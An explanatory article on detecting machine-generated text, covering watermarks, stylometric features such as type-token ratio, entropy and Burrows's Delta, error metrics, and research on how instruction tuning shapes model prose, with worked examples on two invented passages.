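# Detecting machine-generated text with classical classifiers: how stylistic evidence works and where it runs out

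## What a detector can go on when a text carries no marker

Detecting machine-generated text means judging whether a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, produced the wording of a passage. The task became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and fluent essays, reviews and reports became almost free to produce. Some detectors look for a signal that the model's maker planted in the text. Others rely on the writing alone. They measure the style of each text as a set of numbers, then train a statistical classifier, such as logistic regression or a random forest, to separate human from machine texts by those numbers, a method older than language models. People call these classical classifiers to distinguish them from detectors that are large neural networks.

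A student pastes a 600-word essay into a submission box. The teacher wants to know whether the student or a model wrote it, but has only the plain text, with no file, drafts or record of the program it was copied from.

### Watermarks, metadata and writing logs

The easiest way to tell whether a machine wrote a text would be a provenance marker, meaning evidence of origin that travels with the text or that someone keeps about it. Metadata is the most familiar kind. Under the open C2PA standard, software attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file, recording which program made or processed it. When someone copies the text out of the file, the note isn't copied with it. For that reason, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, but asks for metadata as well for most other content.

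Exam software can log keystrokes, pauses and revisions as a student writes. People leave irregular traces in these logs, such as backtracking and bursts of typing. Hao (2026), drawing on work at the testing organisation ETS, explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that these traces largely disappear when a writer pastes in or retypes a finished text. But a log exists only if software was recording while the student wrote.

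A text watermark is in the choice of words. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at many steps several candidates would serve equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" will do, and a random number normally decides between them. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes replacing that random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they match it more often than they would by chance.

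In a cruder scheme, which Hao credits to Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the key picks out a subset of the vocabulary at each step and the model favours tokens from it. Suppose the subset is always half the vocabulary. Ordinary text of 200 tokens will then contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If the watermarked model chooses favoured tokens 65% of the time, the count is 130, more than four standard deviations above chance. In a passage of 50 tokens, the same 65% gives 32 or 33 against an expected 25, only about two standard deviations above chance, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging human writers will miss many watermarked passages of that length.

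Editing weakens the signal quickly because each token choice depends on the tokens before it. If the key reads the four preceding tokens, replacing a quarter of all tokens at random leaves only 0.75⁵ of the choices intact, about 24%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its own watermark. With a false-positive target of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematical text, which leaves less freedom in word choice. Translation defeats the mark altogether, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026).

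The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable format since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The United States has no equivalent federal rule, though several states have acted, according to CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp*.

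Most of the text a teacher has to judge still carries no marker. Human writing never had one, and models wrote a great deal before any rule applied. Google already watermarks most of its generated text, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, and Anthropic marks the output of supported models worldwide. OpenAI's launch in October 2026 was narrower, covering ChatGPT text within the EU and letting developers elsewhere opt in, so an essay that a student in Toronto took from ChatGPT at that point would have had no watermark. Hao points out that no one can add a watermark to the models already free to download. The EU code also excludes texts under 200 tokens, which Uuk (2026) puts at roughly 150 words in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

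Even where a watermark exists, the teacher probably cannot test for it. Each company has its own key and can recognise only text from its own models. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, media and educational organisations.

A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model handled the text, but weaker evidence of who composed it, because a student may have written an essay in Spanish and asked the model to translate it. Anthropic concedes that its mark cannot separate a text that Claude, its model, wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. A teacher can learn almost nothing from a missing watermark. The essay may come from a student, from another company's model, from a model with no watermark, or from a marked draft that the student reworded. With OpenAI's miss rate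 of 5% on longer passages, a missing watermark would be informative only if the teacher already knew that any machine draft came unedited from a model with its watermark switched on. Hao therefore treats watermarking as a source of positive evidence that cannot verify human authorship.

Without a marker, a detector has only the style of the text to go on. The EU code calls detecting content without its marking "forensic detection". The code makes it optional because its drafters judged in June 2026 that such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

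### Measuring style: from the Federalist papers to Delta

The measurement of writing style, or stylometry, began with questions about particular authors. Its classic case is *The Federalist*, a series of 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the shared name "Publius". Hamilton and Madison both had claims to the same twelve essays. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the dispute by counting small words that a writer uses without thinking, and ignored what the essays argued.

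The word "upon" was the most useful. Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words, Madison about 0.2 times. A disputed essay of 2,000 words should therefore contain about six uses if Hamilton wrote it and 0.4 if Madison did. If uses fall independently of one another, the probability of finding none is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, under Hamilton and e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%, under Madison, so the absence of this one word favors Madison by a ratio of about 270 to 1. In real writing, uses of a word tend to cluster, so Mosteller and Wallace fitted a distribution that allows for more variation, and they combined the evidence of some thirty words. They attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison.

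John Burrows turned the same intuition into a general tool in 2002. His measure, Delta, starts from the most frequent words in a collection of texts. For each word it takes the rate in a given text, subtracts the average rate across the collection and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a z-score. The distance between a disputed text and a candidate author is then

Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(text) − zᵢ(author)|

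over the n chosen words, and the candidate with the smallest Δ is the likeliest author. Standardising matters because "the" would otherwise swamp everything rarer. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, explains why frequent function words work so well: writers choose them unconsciously and find them hard to manipulate. Mikros also describes a refinement by Evert and colleagues (2017), who proposed that authors differ in their overall pattern of preferences relative to a norm, and that the size of any single deviation matters less. Courts have heard arguments of a related kind. In the Unabomber case, twelve expressions, among them "at any rate" and "presumably", tied the bomber's manifesto to writings by Ted Kaczynski. Each is ordinary, and it was their combination that pointed to one man.

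### Why detection is harder than attribution

In all these cases, investigators had a short list of suspects and writing samples from each. Mosteller and Wallace could estimate how often Madison used "upon" because they had plenty of his undisputed writing. Attribution compares a text with the candidates' samples, so Delta always returns the nearest candidate, even when the true author is not on the list.

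The teacher with the pasted essay has nothing comparable to check it against. "Human" covers everyone who writes English, in every genre and at every level of skill, and they don't all use "upon" at the same rate. "Machine" also covers a changing range of styles, because new models appear every few months and a single model can change its register on request or copy a voice from a short sample. A classifier trained on human and machine texts learns how certain people differ from certain models under certain instructions. Its developer has to test whether those differences hold in other cases.

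Machine-generated text without a marker can still differ in style from human writing. Mikros cites O'Sullivan (2025), who applied Burrows's Delta to creative writing and found that human texts and model imitations fell in distinct regions. When Mikros had GPT-4o imitate literary authors, its imitations of a given author clustered together, apart from that author's genuine work. But Zaitsu and colleagues (2025) found that, in Japanese, the newer o1 model wrote more like people than GPT-4o did. By default, models also tend towards standardised grammar and statistically average phrasing. Schools reward the same qualities in five-paragraph essays, so a competent student essay may contain nothing that marks it as human.

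Sometimes an examiner can compare a text with known samples. A teacher who has a dozen earlier essays by the same student can check whether the new one fits them, which is much closer to what Burrows was doing. A bad fit would show only that something had changed, and a tutor's help could also cause that. In standardised tests, where the questions are few and fixed, examiners can instead collect machine-written samples. Hao and a colleague built a detector called GPTCollider on this principle. An examiner generates a large pool of essays for each question, perhaps 200, and looks for substantial overlap between the pool and a candidate's essay. The approach fails when teachers set their own questions, because nobody can generate the pool in advance.

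### Three families of detector

A classical classifier works on features, which are numbers computed from the text, such as mean sentence length or the rate of a function word. Its developer computes the features for texts of known origin and fits a model, such as logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest or boosted trees, that combines them into a single score. At least in the simpler models, the developer can see which features drove a decision, which matters when a student asks why an essay was suspect. Hao adds that feature-based detectors tend to carry over better to new questions and new language models, because the features describe broad habits of style.

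Likelihood-based detectors need little or no training on labelled texts. They run the passage through a language model and measure how predictable each token was. A text's perplexity reflects the average surprise per token, and a low value counts as a sign of machine origin because models tend to write text that models find likely. DetectGPT (Mitchell et al., 2023) makes many small rewrites of the passage and checks whether they are less probable than the original, as they usually are for machine text. Detectors rarely have access to the probabilities of the model under suspicion. Hao tested essays from GPT-4 through GPT-5, but most of these models did not allow a direct perplexity calculation, so Hao used the much older GPT-2 as a common yardstick. Hao then fed the GPT-2 figures into boosted trees, which makes that system a classical classifier built on likelihood features.

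Neural detectors learn from raw text instead of from features chosen in advance. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa on human and machine texts until it separates them. Yan and colleagues (2023) reached high accuracy this way with only hundreds of essays from a large-scale writing test. Hao rates these detectors slightly above feature-based ones when the training data match the test data, but warns that performance may fall sharply on unfamiliar questions, genres or models. It is also hard to say why a neural detector flagged a particular essay.

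Commercial products such as Turnitin's detector or GPTZero may draw on any of these approaches, so an error rate measured on one product can't be generalized to a whole family of detectors. Asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay is unreliable, because Hao reports high rates of both false positives and false negatives.

### Counting the errors

Every detector that produces a score needs a threshold above which it flags a text, and every threshold produces some mixture of two mistakes. Suppose a detector has scored 200 essays of known origin, with these results:

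| True origin | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of machine-generated texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake, here 5 out of 100. Lowering the threshold raises both. Either rate means little without the other, since a detector that flags every text has a true-positive rate of 100%.

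F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated, here 80 of 85, or 94%. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate, here 80%. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.94 × 0.80 / (0.94 + 0.80), or 0.86. Treating human texts as the class to find gives an F1 of 0.88, and the average of the two scores, 0.87, is the macro F1. Precision depends on the mix of texts as well as on the detector. With 900 human essays instead of 100 and the same error rates, there would be 45 false flags, and F1 would drop to 0.71.

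AUC, the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate, does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. If three machine essays score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two human essays score 0.6 and 0.2, the machine essay scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means the detector tends to score human texts above machine ones.

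AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it averages over every threshold, including ones no school would use. Suppose 5% of human writers produce prose so regular that the detector scores it as more machine-like than any machine text, and all other human writers score below every machine text. Each machine text then scores higher than 95% of the human ones, so the AUC is 0.95. But a school that accepts false accusations against at most 1% of honest students would have to set its threshold above every machine text, and it would catch none.

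## Turning a text into measurements

The developer of a classical classifier has to choose which features of a text to measure before training it. The number of features varies widely. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses 14, *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) starts with 38, and *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) computes 284, from word endings to emotional vocabulary. Many of these features are counts and ratios that anyone can check by hand.

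Two short passages, invented for the purpose, make the arithmetic concrete. Each has 60 words in four sentences. One is a stock essay opening:

> Technology plays an important role in modern society, and it affects people of every age. Some people believe that technology has made life easier, while others believe that it is harmful. Technology has many advantages, but it also has many disadvantages that people should consider. In this essay, I will discuss both sides of the issue and explain my opinion.

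The other is looser and personal:

> My grandmother never trusted the phone. She would hold it an inch from her ear, as if it might bite, and shout the weather at whoever had been foolish enough to call. I miss the shouting. Last week I rang her old number by mistake, and a man in Leeds told me, quite kindly, that it was raining there too.

Neither is evidence about how real students or real models write.

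### Vocabulary

The usual measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, V/N, where N is the number of running words (tokens) and V is the number of distinct words (types), ignoring capitals. In the stock passage, five words occur three times each ("technology", "people", "it", "that", "has"), five occur twice ("in", "and", "of", "believe", "many") and 35 occur once. That makes 45 types, so the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. In the personal passage, "the" and "it" occur three times, "her", "and" and "I" occur twice, and the other 48 words occur once. That makes 53 types, so the ratio is 53/60, or 0.88.

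Linguists call a word that occurs only once a hapax. Pudasaini and colleagues divide the number of hapaxes by the number of types, which gives 35/45, or 0.78, for the stock passage and 48/53, or 0.91, for the personal one. Dividing by all 60 words instead would give 0.58 and 0.80, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which denominator each one uses.

Shannon entropy takes in the whole distribution of words. If p is the share of the passage that a given word takes up, the entropy is

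H = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over all types. It is highest when every word is different, which for 60 words gives log₂ 60, or 5.91 bits. In the stock passage each word that occurs three times has p = 0.05 and contributes 0.05 × 4.32, or 0.216. Each word that occurs twice contributes 0.164 and each hapax 0.098. The total is 5 × 0.216 + 5 × 0.164 + 35 × 0.098, or 5.34 bits after rounding. The personal passage comes to 5.65. Here too, definitions differ under a single name. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* computes entropy over words as they appear, whereas Pudasaini and colleagues first reduce words to their dictionary forms, which can merge "shout" with "shouting".

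All of these numbers depend on length. In the stock passage, the type-token ratio is 15/15, or 1, after the first sentence, 26/31, or 0.84, after the second, and 33/45, or 0.73, after the third. It falls because topic words and grammatical words repeat, even as new words appear. In longer texts, V tends to grow roughly in proportion to a power of N, often not far from the square root. With an exponent of exactly one half, a text four times as long has twice the vocabulary and half the type-token ratio, so an essay that scores 0.60 at 250 words would score about 0.30 at 1,000 with no change of style. If the machine essays in a training set are shorter than the human ones, the ratio will separate the two groups because of length alone. Entropy tends to rise with length, because its maximum rises from 5.91 bits at 60 words to 9.23 at 600.

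Developers can cut every text to the same length, average the ratio over a sliding window, or use a measure designed to be less sensitive to text length. One such measure, MTLD, is the average number of words it takes for the running type-token ratio to fall to 0.72. The ratio drops below that level at the 46th word of the stock passage and never does in the personal passage.

Raw counts also depend on text length. Pudasaini and colleagues include plain counts of characters, words, punctuation marks and stopwords (very common words such as "the") among their features. They rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the collection, but a long text still gets a high value. El Attar and colleagues divide most of their counts by the number of tokens, which turns them into rates.

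### Sentence length and readability

Both passages have a mean sentence length of 60/4, or 15 words, but they differ in the standard deviation of their sentence lengths. The stock passage has sentences of 15, 16, 14 and 15 words, so the deviations from the mean are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the standard deviation is √(2/4), or 0.7. The personal passage has sentences of 6, 26, 4 and 24 words, so the deviations are −9, 11, −11 and 9, and the standard deviation is √(404/4), or 10.0.

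Even a gap that large is fragile when it rests on only four sentences. If the writer of the stock passage had put a semicolon after "consider" and continued with "in this essay", the sentence lengths would be 15, 16 and 29. The mean would rise to 20 and the spread would be nine times as large, at 6.4. In a 600-word essay of 40 sentences, the same change would barely affect the spread.

Many detection papers call this spread "burstiness", but some use the word for the spread of perplexity from sentence to sentence, and others for unevenness in how often words occur. One formula for this unevenness is (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the word counts. It runs from −1, when every word occurs equally often, towards 1, when a few words dominate. The 45 distinct words in the stock passage have a mean count of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.67, which gives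 −0.33. The personal passage gives −0.44. The personal passage is therefore far burstier than the stock passage by sentence length but less bursty by word frequency, so a claim that human writing is "bursty" is ambiguous unless its author states which quantity was measured.

Readability formulas combine sentence length with word length. The best known is Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

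Higher scores mean easier text. The stock passage has 104 syllables and scores 45, roughly the level of a difficult magazine article. The personal passage has 74 syllables and scores 87. Both average 15 words a sentence, so the whole difference in score comes from long words like "disadvantages".

| Feature | Stock opening | Personal passage |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Hapaxes / types | 0.78 | 0.91 |
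| Word entropy (bits) | 5.34 | 5.65 |
| Mean sentence length (words) | 15 | 15 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| Burstiness of word frequencies | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 45 | 87 |

### Function words and parts of speech

Function words are articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions, and the feature is the rate of each one per hundred or per thousand words. These rates are useful because they depend less on the subject of a text than the rates of other words do, but measuring them takes a fair amount of text. "The" makes up roughly 6% of English prose, so a 60-word passage should contain 3.6 of them, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 if uses fall independently. The stock passage has one and the personal passage has three, and neither count is unusual. At 600 words the expected count is 36 with a standard deviation of about 6, so random variation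 is smaller relative to the count and the rate starts to be informative.

Function words also reflect register, the kind of writing a situation calls for. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reduces function-word frequencies to a few dimensions and compares essays with encyclopedia entries. Human essays and human Wikipedia articles differed widely on the main dimension, but under one of the prompts tested, ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries did not differ significantly on it (p = 0.70). A detector can use this similarity only by comparing many texts, because a single essay doesn't show how its writer would write an encyclopedia entry.

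Part-of-speech features depend even less on content. A program called a tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adverb and so on, and the classifier receives the share of each label or the frequency of short label sequences. "My grandmother never trusted the phone" and "His brother rarely answered the door" share no content words, but both become possessive, noun, adverb, verb, determiner, noun. Some developers also compute the Shannon entropy of the labels.

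The most developed scheme of this kind comes from the linguist Douglas Biber, who chose 66 grammatical and lexical features to describe how speech differs from writing. They include hedges such as "almost", passives that name no agent, and nominalisations, or nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness"). Biber found that such features increase and decrease together, and grouped them into dimensions, one of which runs from involved, conversational language to dense, informational language.

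### N-grams and TF-IDF

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive items. The word bigrams of "I miss the shouting" are "I miss", "miss the" and "the shouting". Character n-grams are sequences of letters and spaces, so the trigrams of "the phone" are "the", "he ", "e p", " ph", "pho", "hon" and "one". They capture word endings, punctuation habits and common short words without a tagger or a word list. There are many more possible n-grams than words, so developers usually keep only the few thousand most frequent.

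Repeated n-grams can help distinguish a writer. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in its large collection of model text and 870 in its human collection. It also finds that people use a wider range of words and phrases. The raw counts are comparable only to the extent that the two collections are similar in size, but the phrase is an example of how a model can repeat itself across texts without repeating anything within a single text.

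Developers commonly weight n-grams by TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency:

weight(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(D / df(t))

where tf is how often term t occurs in document d, D is the number of documents and df is the number that contain t. In a collection of 1,000 essays, a word that turns up in ten of them gets a multiplier of ln 100, or 4.6. "The" turns up in all of them and gets ln 1, which is zero. Search engines want this, because rare words identify what a text is about. For judging style it throws away some of the best evidence. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) makes the same contrast between research on the content of political texts, which often removes common words or weights them down, and Burrows's Delta, which relies on them. Some software adds one to the logarithm, so that common words keep a small weight. A developer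 who uses TF-IDF with its usual settings should expect a classifier that has partly learned topics.

Restricting the vocabulary to common words reduces the influence of a text's subject matter. Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, took 744 excerpts of French fiction and had five models summarise each one, then write new stories from the summaries in the style of the original authors. Their classifier gave each text the majority label of its five nearest neighbours, using TF-IDF weights of the most frequent words. With the five most frequent words, it separated human from machine texts with 82.7% accuracy, only slightly better than the 81% it would have reached by labelling every text "machine". Accuracy rose to 96.9% with 100 words but fell to 88.8% with 5,000, probably because rarer words reflect the plot, which each machine story shares with its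 human source.

The machine stories also split into two clusters unrelated to authors or subjects. Pawłowski and Walkowiak traced the split to their own procedure. When a story was too short, they had asked the model for a longer one, and the features differed between stories from the first and second requests.

### Burrows's Delta on machine text

Delta, introduced earlier as the mean absolute difference between two texts' z-scores, can be written more simply. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that the collection's average rate cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another, leaving

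Δ = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ(text 1) − pᵢ(text 2)| / σᵢ

where pᵢ is the rate of word i in each text and σᵢ is its standard deviation across the collection. If "the" varies by ten uses per thousand words from text to text and "upon" by one, then a gap of 2.8 uses of "upon" adds as much to the distance as a gap of 28 uses of "the". Each word's share of the total is visible, so an investigator can list the words that pushed two texts apart.

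A variant called Cosine Delta compares the direction of two z-score profiles and ignores their size. It scales each profile to length one, sums the products zᵢ(text 1) × zᵢ(text 2), and subtracts the sum from one. Two texts that overuse the same words come out close even if one overuses them more. Pronin and Kazartsev found that Cosine Delta performed consistently well in clustering tests on English, French and German novels. A detector can use the z-scores themselves as features, or the distances from a text to the average human and average machine profiles.

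The best-known application of Delta to model prose is O'Sullivan's *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (2025). It compares 250 stories by paid online workers with 130 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, all written from two prompts about a person who falls in love with an artificial human. The workers wrote 150 to 500 words each. O'Sullivan measured Delta on the 100 most frequent words and merged the nearest texts step by step into a tree. Stories from each model clustered tightly, GPT-4's most of all, while the human stories spread widely and a few from GPT-3.5 landed among them. The human stories varied more partly because they had many authors and the machine stories only three. O'Sullivan also warns against using such evidence to accuse students, whose style shifts with the task, their health and the help they get.

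Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, tested several versions of Delta on Russian diaries and machine imitations of them. They scored each by the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the clusters match the true groups (0 is chance, 1 is a perfect match). Classic Delta on single words scored about 0.53, cosine distance on trigrams about 0.70, and a fine-tuned neural model only 0.28. Computing either Delta requires no labeled texts, but someone still has to look at the clusters and decide which one is human.

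Short texts remain a problem. Because its samples average only 244 words, *Voice Under Revision* (2026) leaves word-frequency Delta out of its main analysis and uses it only as a further check. Results like O'Sullivan's are about groups of stories, so they can be sound even when the position of any single story is uncertain.

### Perplexity as a feature

The features so far need only the text and perhaps a comparison collection. Perplexity also needs a language model to serve as a reference. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th token given the tokens before it, then over N tokens

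perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ pᵢ)

Suppose a language model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, which average 1.75, so the perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A classical classifier can use perplexity as a feature, as in Hao's system, and a developer can add the spread of perplexity across sentences as another.

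Feature names can mislead. The "predictability score" of Pudasaini and colleagues is the mean negative log probability of a document's words, with probabilities taken from that document's own word frequencies rather than from a language model. This equals the Shannon entropy of the document's words, so using both features in a classifier may supply almost the same number twice.

Perplexity also depends on the reference used to compute it. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured it with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, built from human writing of the matching kind. For essays, they compared 2,934 well-graded student essays with essays that models wrote on the same seven assignments. They also counted word pairs that never occur in the human collection. On these n-gram measures, all nine frontier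 and near-frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, wrote less predictable text than people did. Likelihood-based detectors assume that machine text is more predictable, which may still be true when a large neural model does the scoring. A developer who adds perplexity to a classifier should therefore use the data to determine whether high or low values are suspicious.

### What researchers have measured in model prose

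*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) is the fullest summary of the early evidence, covering 44 studies that compared model text with human text. The studies agree fairly well that model prose has more nouns, determiners and prepositions, more nominalisation, fewer adverbs, more repetition and a more impersonal tone. Two studies report that sentence lengths vary less in model text than in human writing. The studies disagree about whether models or humans write longer sentences on average, and their findings on word length also conflict.

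Most of this evidence describes one model, GPT-3.5, which supplied text for 25 of the 44 studies. Forty of the studies looked at English. Only nine used more than one prompt wording, and none of those compared the wordings in detail. Such findings can go out of date quickly. Work from 2023 found fewer dashes in model text than in human text, but later models became notorious for their em dashes, and GPT-5.4 then used far fewer.

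Lexical diversity has shifted too. All but two of the studies in the survey that measured it found model text less diverse than human text. But one study in the survey placed human essays between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with GPT-4 the most diverse. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports an average MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, of 191 for model texts and 97 for human texts in its largest group of texts. The comparison also depends on the human writers. A 2024 study by Mizumoto and colleagues, listed in the statistician Alex Reinhart's annotated reading list *llm style*, found GPT-3.5's essays more diverse than those of students learning English. So high lexical diversity can count for or against a machine origin, depending on the model and the human writers.

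The most careful measurement of grammar is in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 12,000 human texts in six categories (academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts) and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. Six models each continued the first chunk for 500 words in the same style, and the researchers compared each continuation with the human author's second chunk on Biber's 66 features. Because both continue the same opening, differences in genre and subject have little effect on the comparison. Removing refusals and unusable answers left 8,290 complete sets.

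These are the rates for GPT-4o, relative to the human texts:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o rate ÷ human rate | Effect size (paired Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The crowd surged forward, shouting." | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That she won is surprising." | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "development" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "strength and courage" | 1.9 | 0.81 |
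| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken." | about 0.5 | not given here |

The last column gives the average difference between paired texts in standard deviations. If the paired differences were normally distributed, a d of 1.38 would mean that the model used more participial clauses in about 92% of pairs, and a d of 0.77 would mean that it used more "that" clauses in about 78%. A classifier using either feature alone would misjudge many texts, so classifiers combine dozens of features.

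A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, correctly identified which of seven sources wrote each text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors came from confusing two sizes of the same model. It misclassified 4.2% of machine texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as machine-generated. The second rate would be alarming in a school, but the researchers say they were not trying to build a detector. These results don't show how well such features work in other genres.

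Vocabulary differed even more than grammar. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, 155 times as often. Ratios for rare words need checking, though. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as the human writers, mainly because one document repeated the name 308 times.

Other studies broadly agree on the noun-heavy style, with exceptions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that model-written essays have 14% more nouns than human ones, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns, whereas the survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc reports fewer adjectives. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) offer a useful way to judge the size of such differences. Because a person's own writing also varies from page to page,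 they divide the average difference between model and human by the standard error of the difference between two consecutive chunks of human text. By this measure, models still moved towards dense, informational prose, by amounts that varied widely between models.

### Why instruction tuning is the main suspect

Developers of a chat model first train a base model to continue text, most of it written by people. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer questions and follow requests. Companies usually add preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. If the odd style came from the base model's training text, it should be there before tuning begins.

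Meta released both base and tuned versions of Llama 3, so Reinhart and colleagues could compare them. The base models used Biber's features at rates close to the human ones, while the tuned versions departed from those rates in much the same directions as GPT-4o. Logistic regression distinguished the tuned models' text from human text with an accuracy of roughly 93 to 98%, but its accuracy on the base models was only about 75%. The 70-billion-parameter model had much the same style as the 8-billion one. Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo, an open family of models. The instruction-tuned model overused rare word pairs more than the base model did, and the version trained to reason overused them even more.

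Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the role of human preferences in word overuse. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model complete 9,853 medical abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the tuned one. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its output than in the real abstracts. They then showed people 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length, with many of these words in one version and few in the other. In 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the version with more of them 52.4% of the time.

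Training rewards whichever answer is likelier to win, so even a small, consistent preference among raters, such as 52 to 48, can push a model towards choosing the favoured word nearly every time. This could explain how a word becomes 29 times as common. The experiment by Juzek and Ward supports the claim that raters have such a preference, but that training amplifies it is an inference. The two abstracts in a pair could also have differed in ways other than the listed words, and the checks for inattentive raters removed almost half of the ratings.

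Clark and colleagues demonstrated amplification directly, with a different pressure. They trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences and penalised it for length. Every event allowed a longer and a shorter phrasing, for instance with or without an optional "that". Without a penalty, the model's preference varied between training runs. With any penalty, and no constraint keeping the model close to its original behaviour, every run settled almost entirely on the shorter form. The model also dropped "that" in constructions it had not met in training, although the habit spread to only one of four unrelated constructions. Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where a checker rewards correct answers regardless of readability, pushes large models towards compressed prose in the same way. Human raters tend to reward longer answers,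 so the two kinds of training may have opposite effects on length.

Neither experiment involved a commercial model, and the companies do not publish enough detail about their tuning to settle the question. But if tuning is the cause, a company can change these habits from one release to the next. Clark and colleagues made 21 comparisons of features linked to difficult reading, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of them.

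## Collecting the training texts and fitting the classifier

A classical classifier will use any measurable difference between the human and machine texts in its training set. Some of these differences are stylistic, but others are accidents of how the texts were collected. For example, the human essays may be longer, or the machine essays may still have their headings. Fitting does not separate the two kinds, and both raise the classifier's score when it is tested on texts from the same collection. The developer therefore has to remove the accidental differences before fitting.

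### Building the corpus

The human texts should date from before ChatGPT's release, because nobody can be sure that people wrote the later ones. If a school collects essays in 2024 and labels them all "human", but models wrote 10% of them, a perfect detector will seem to have a false-positive rate of 10%, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to label some machine-written text as human. The 2025 Voight-Kampff detection task at PAN, a series of contests in text forensics, took its human texts from 19th-century novels, American news articles from 2021 and short pieces that volunteers had written for two earlier studies of how people disguise their style (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*).

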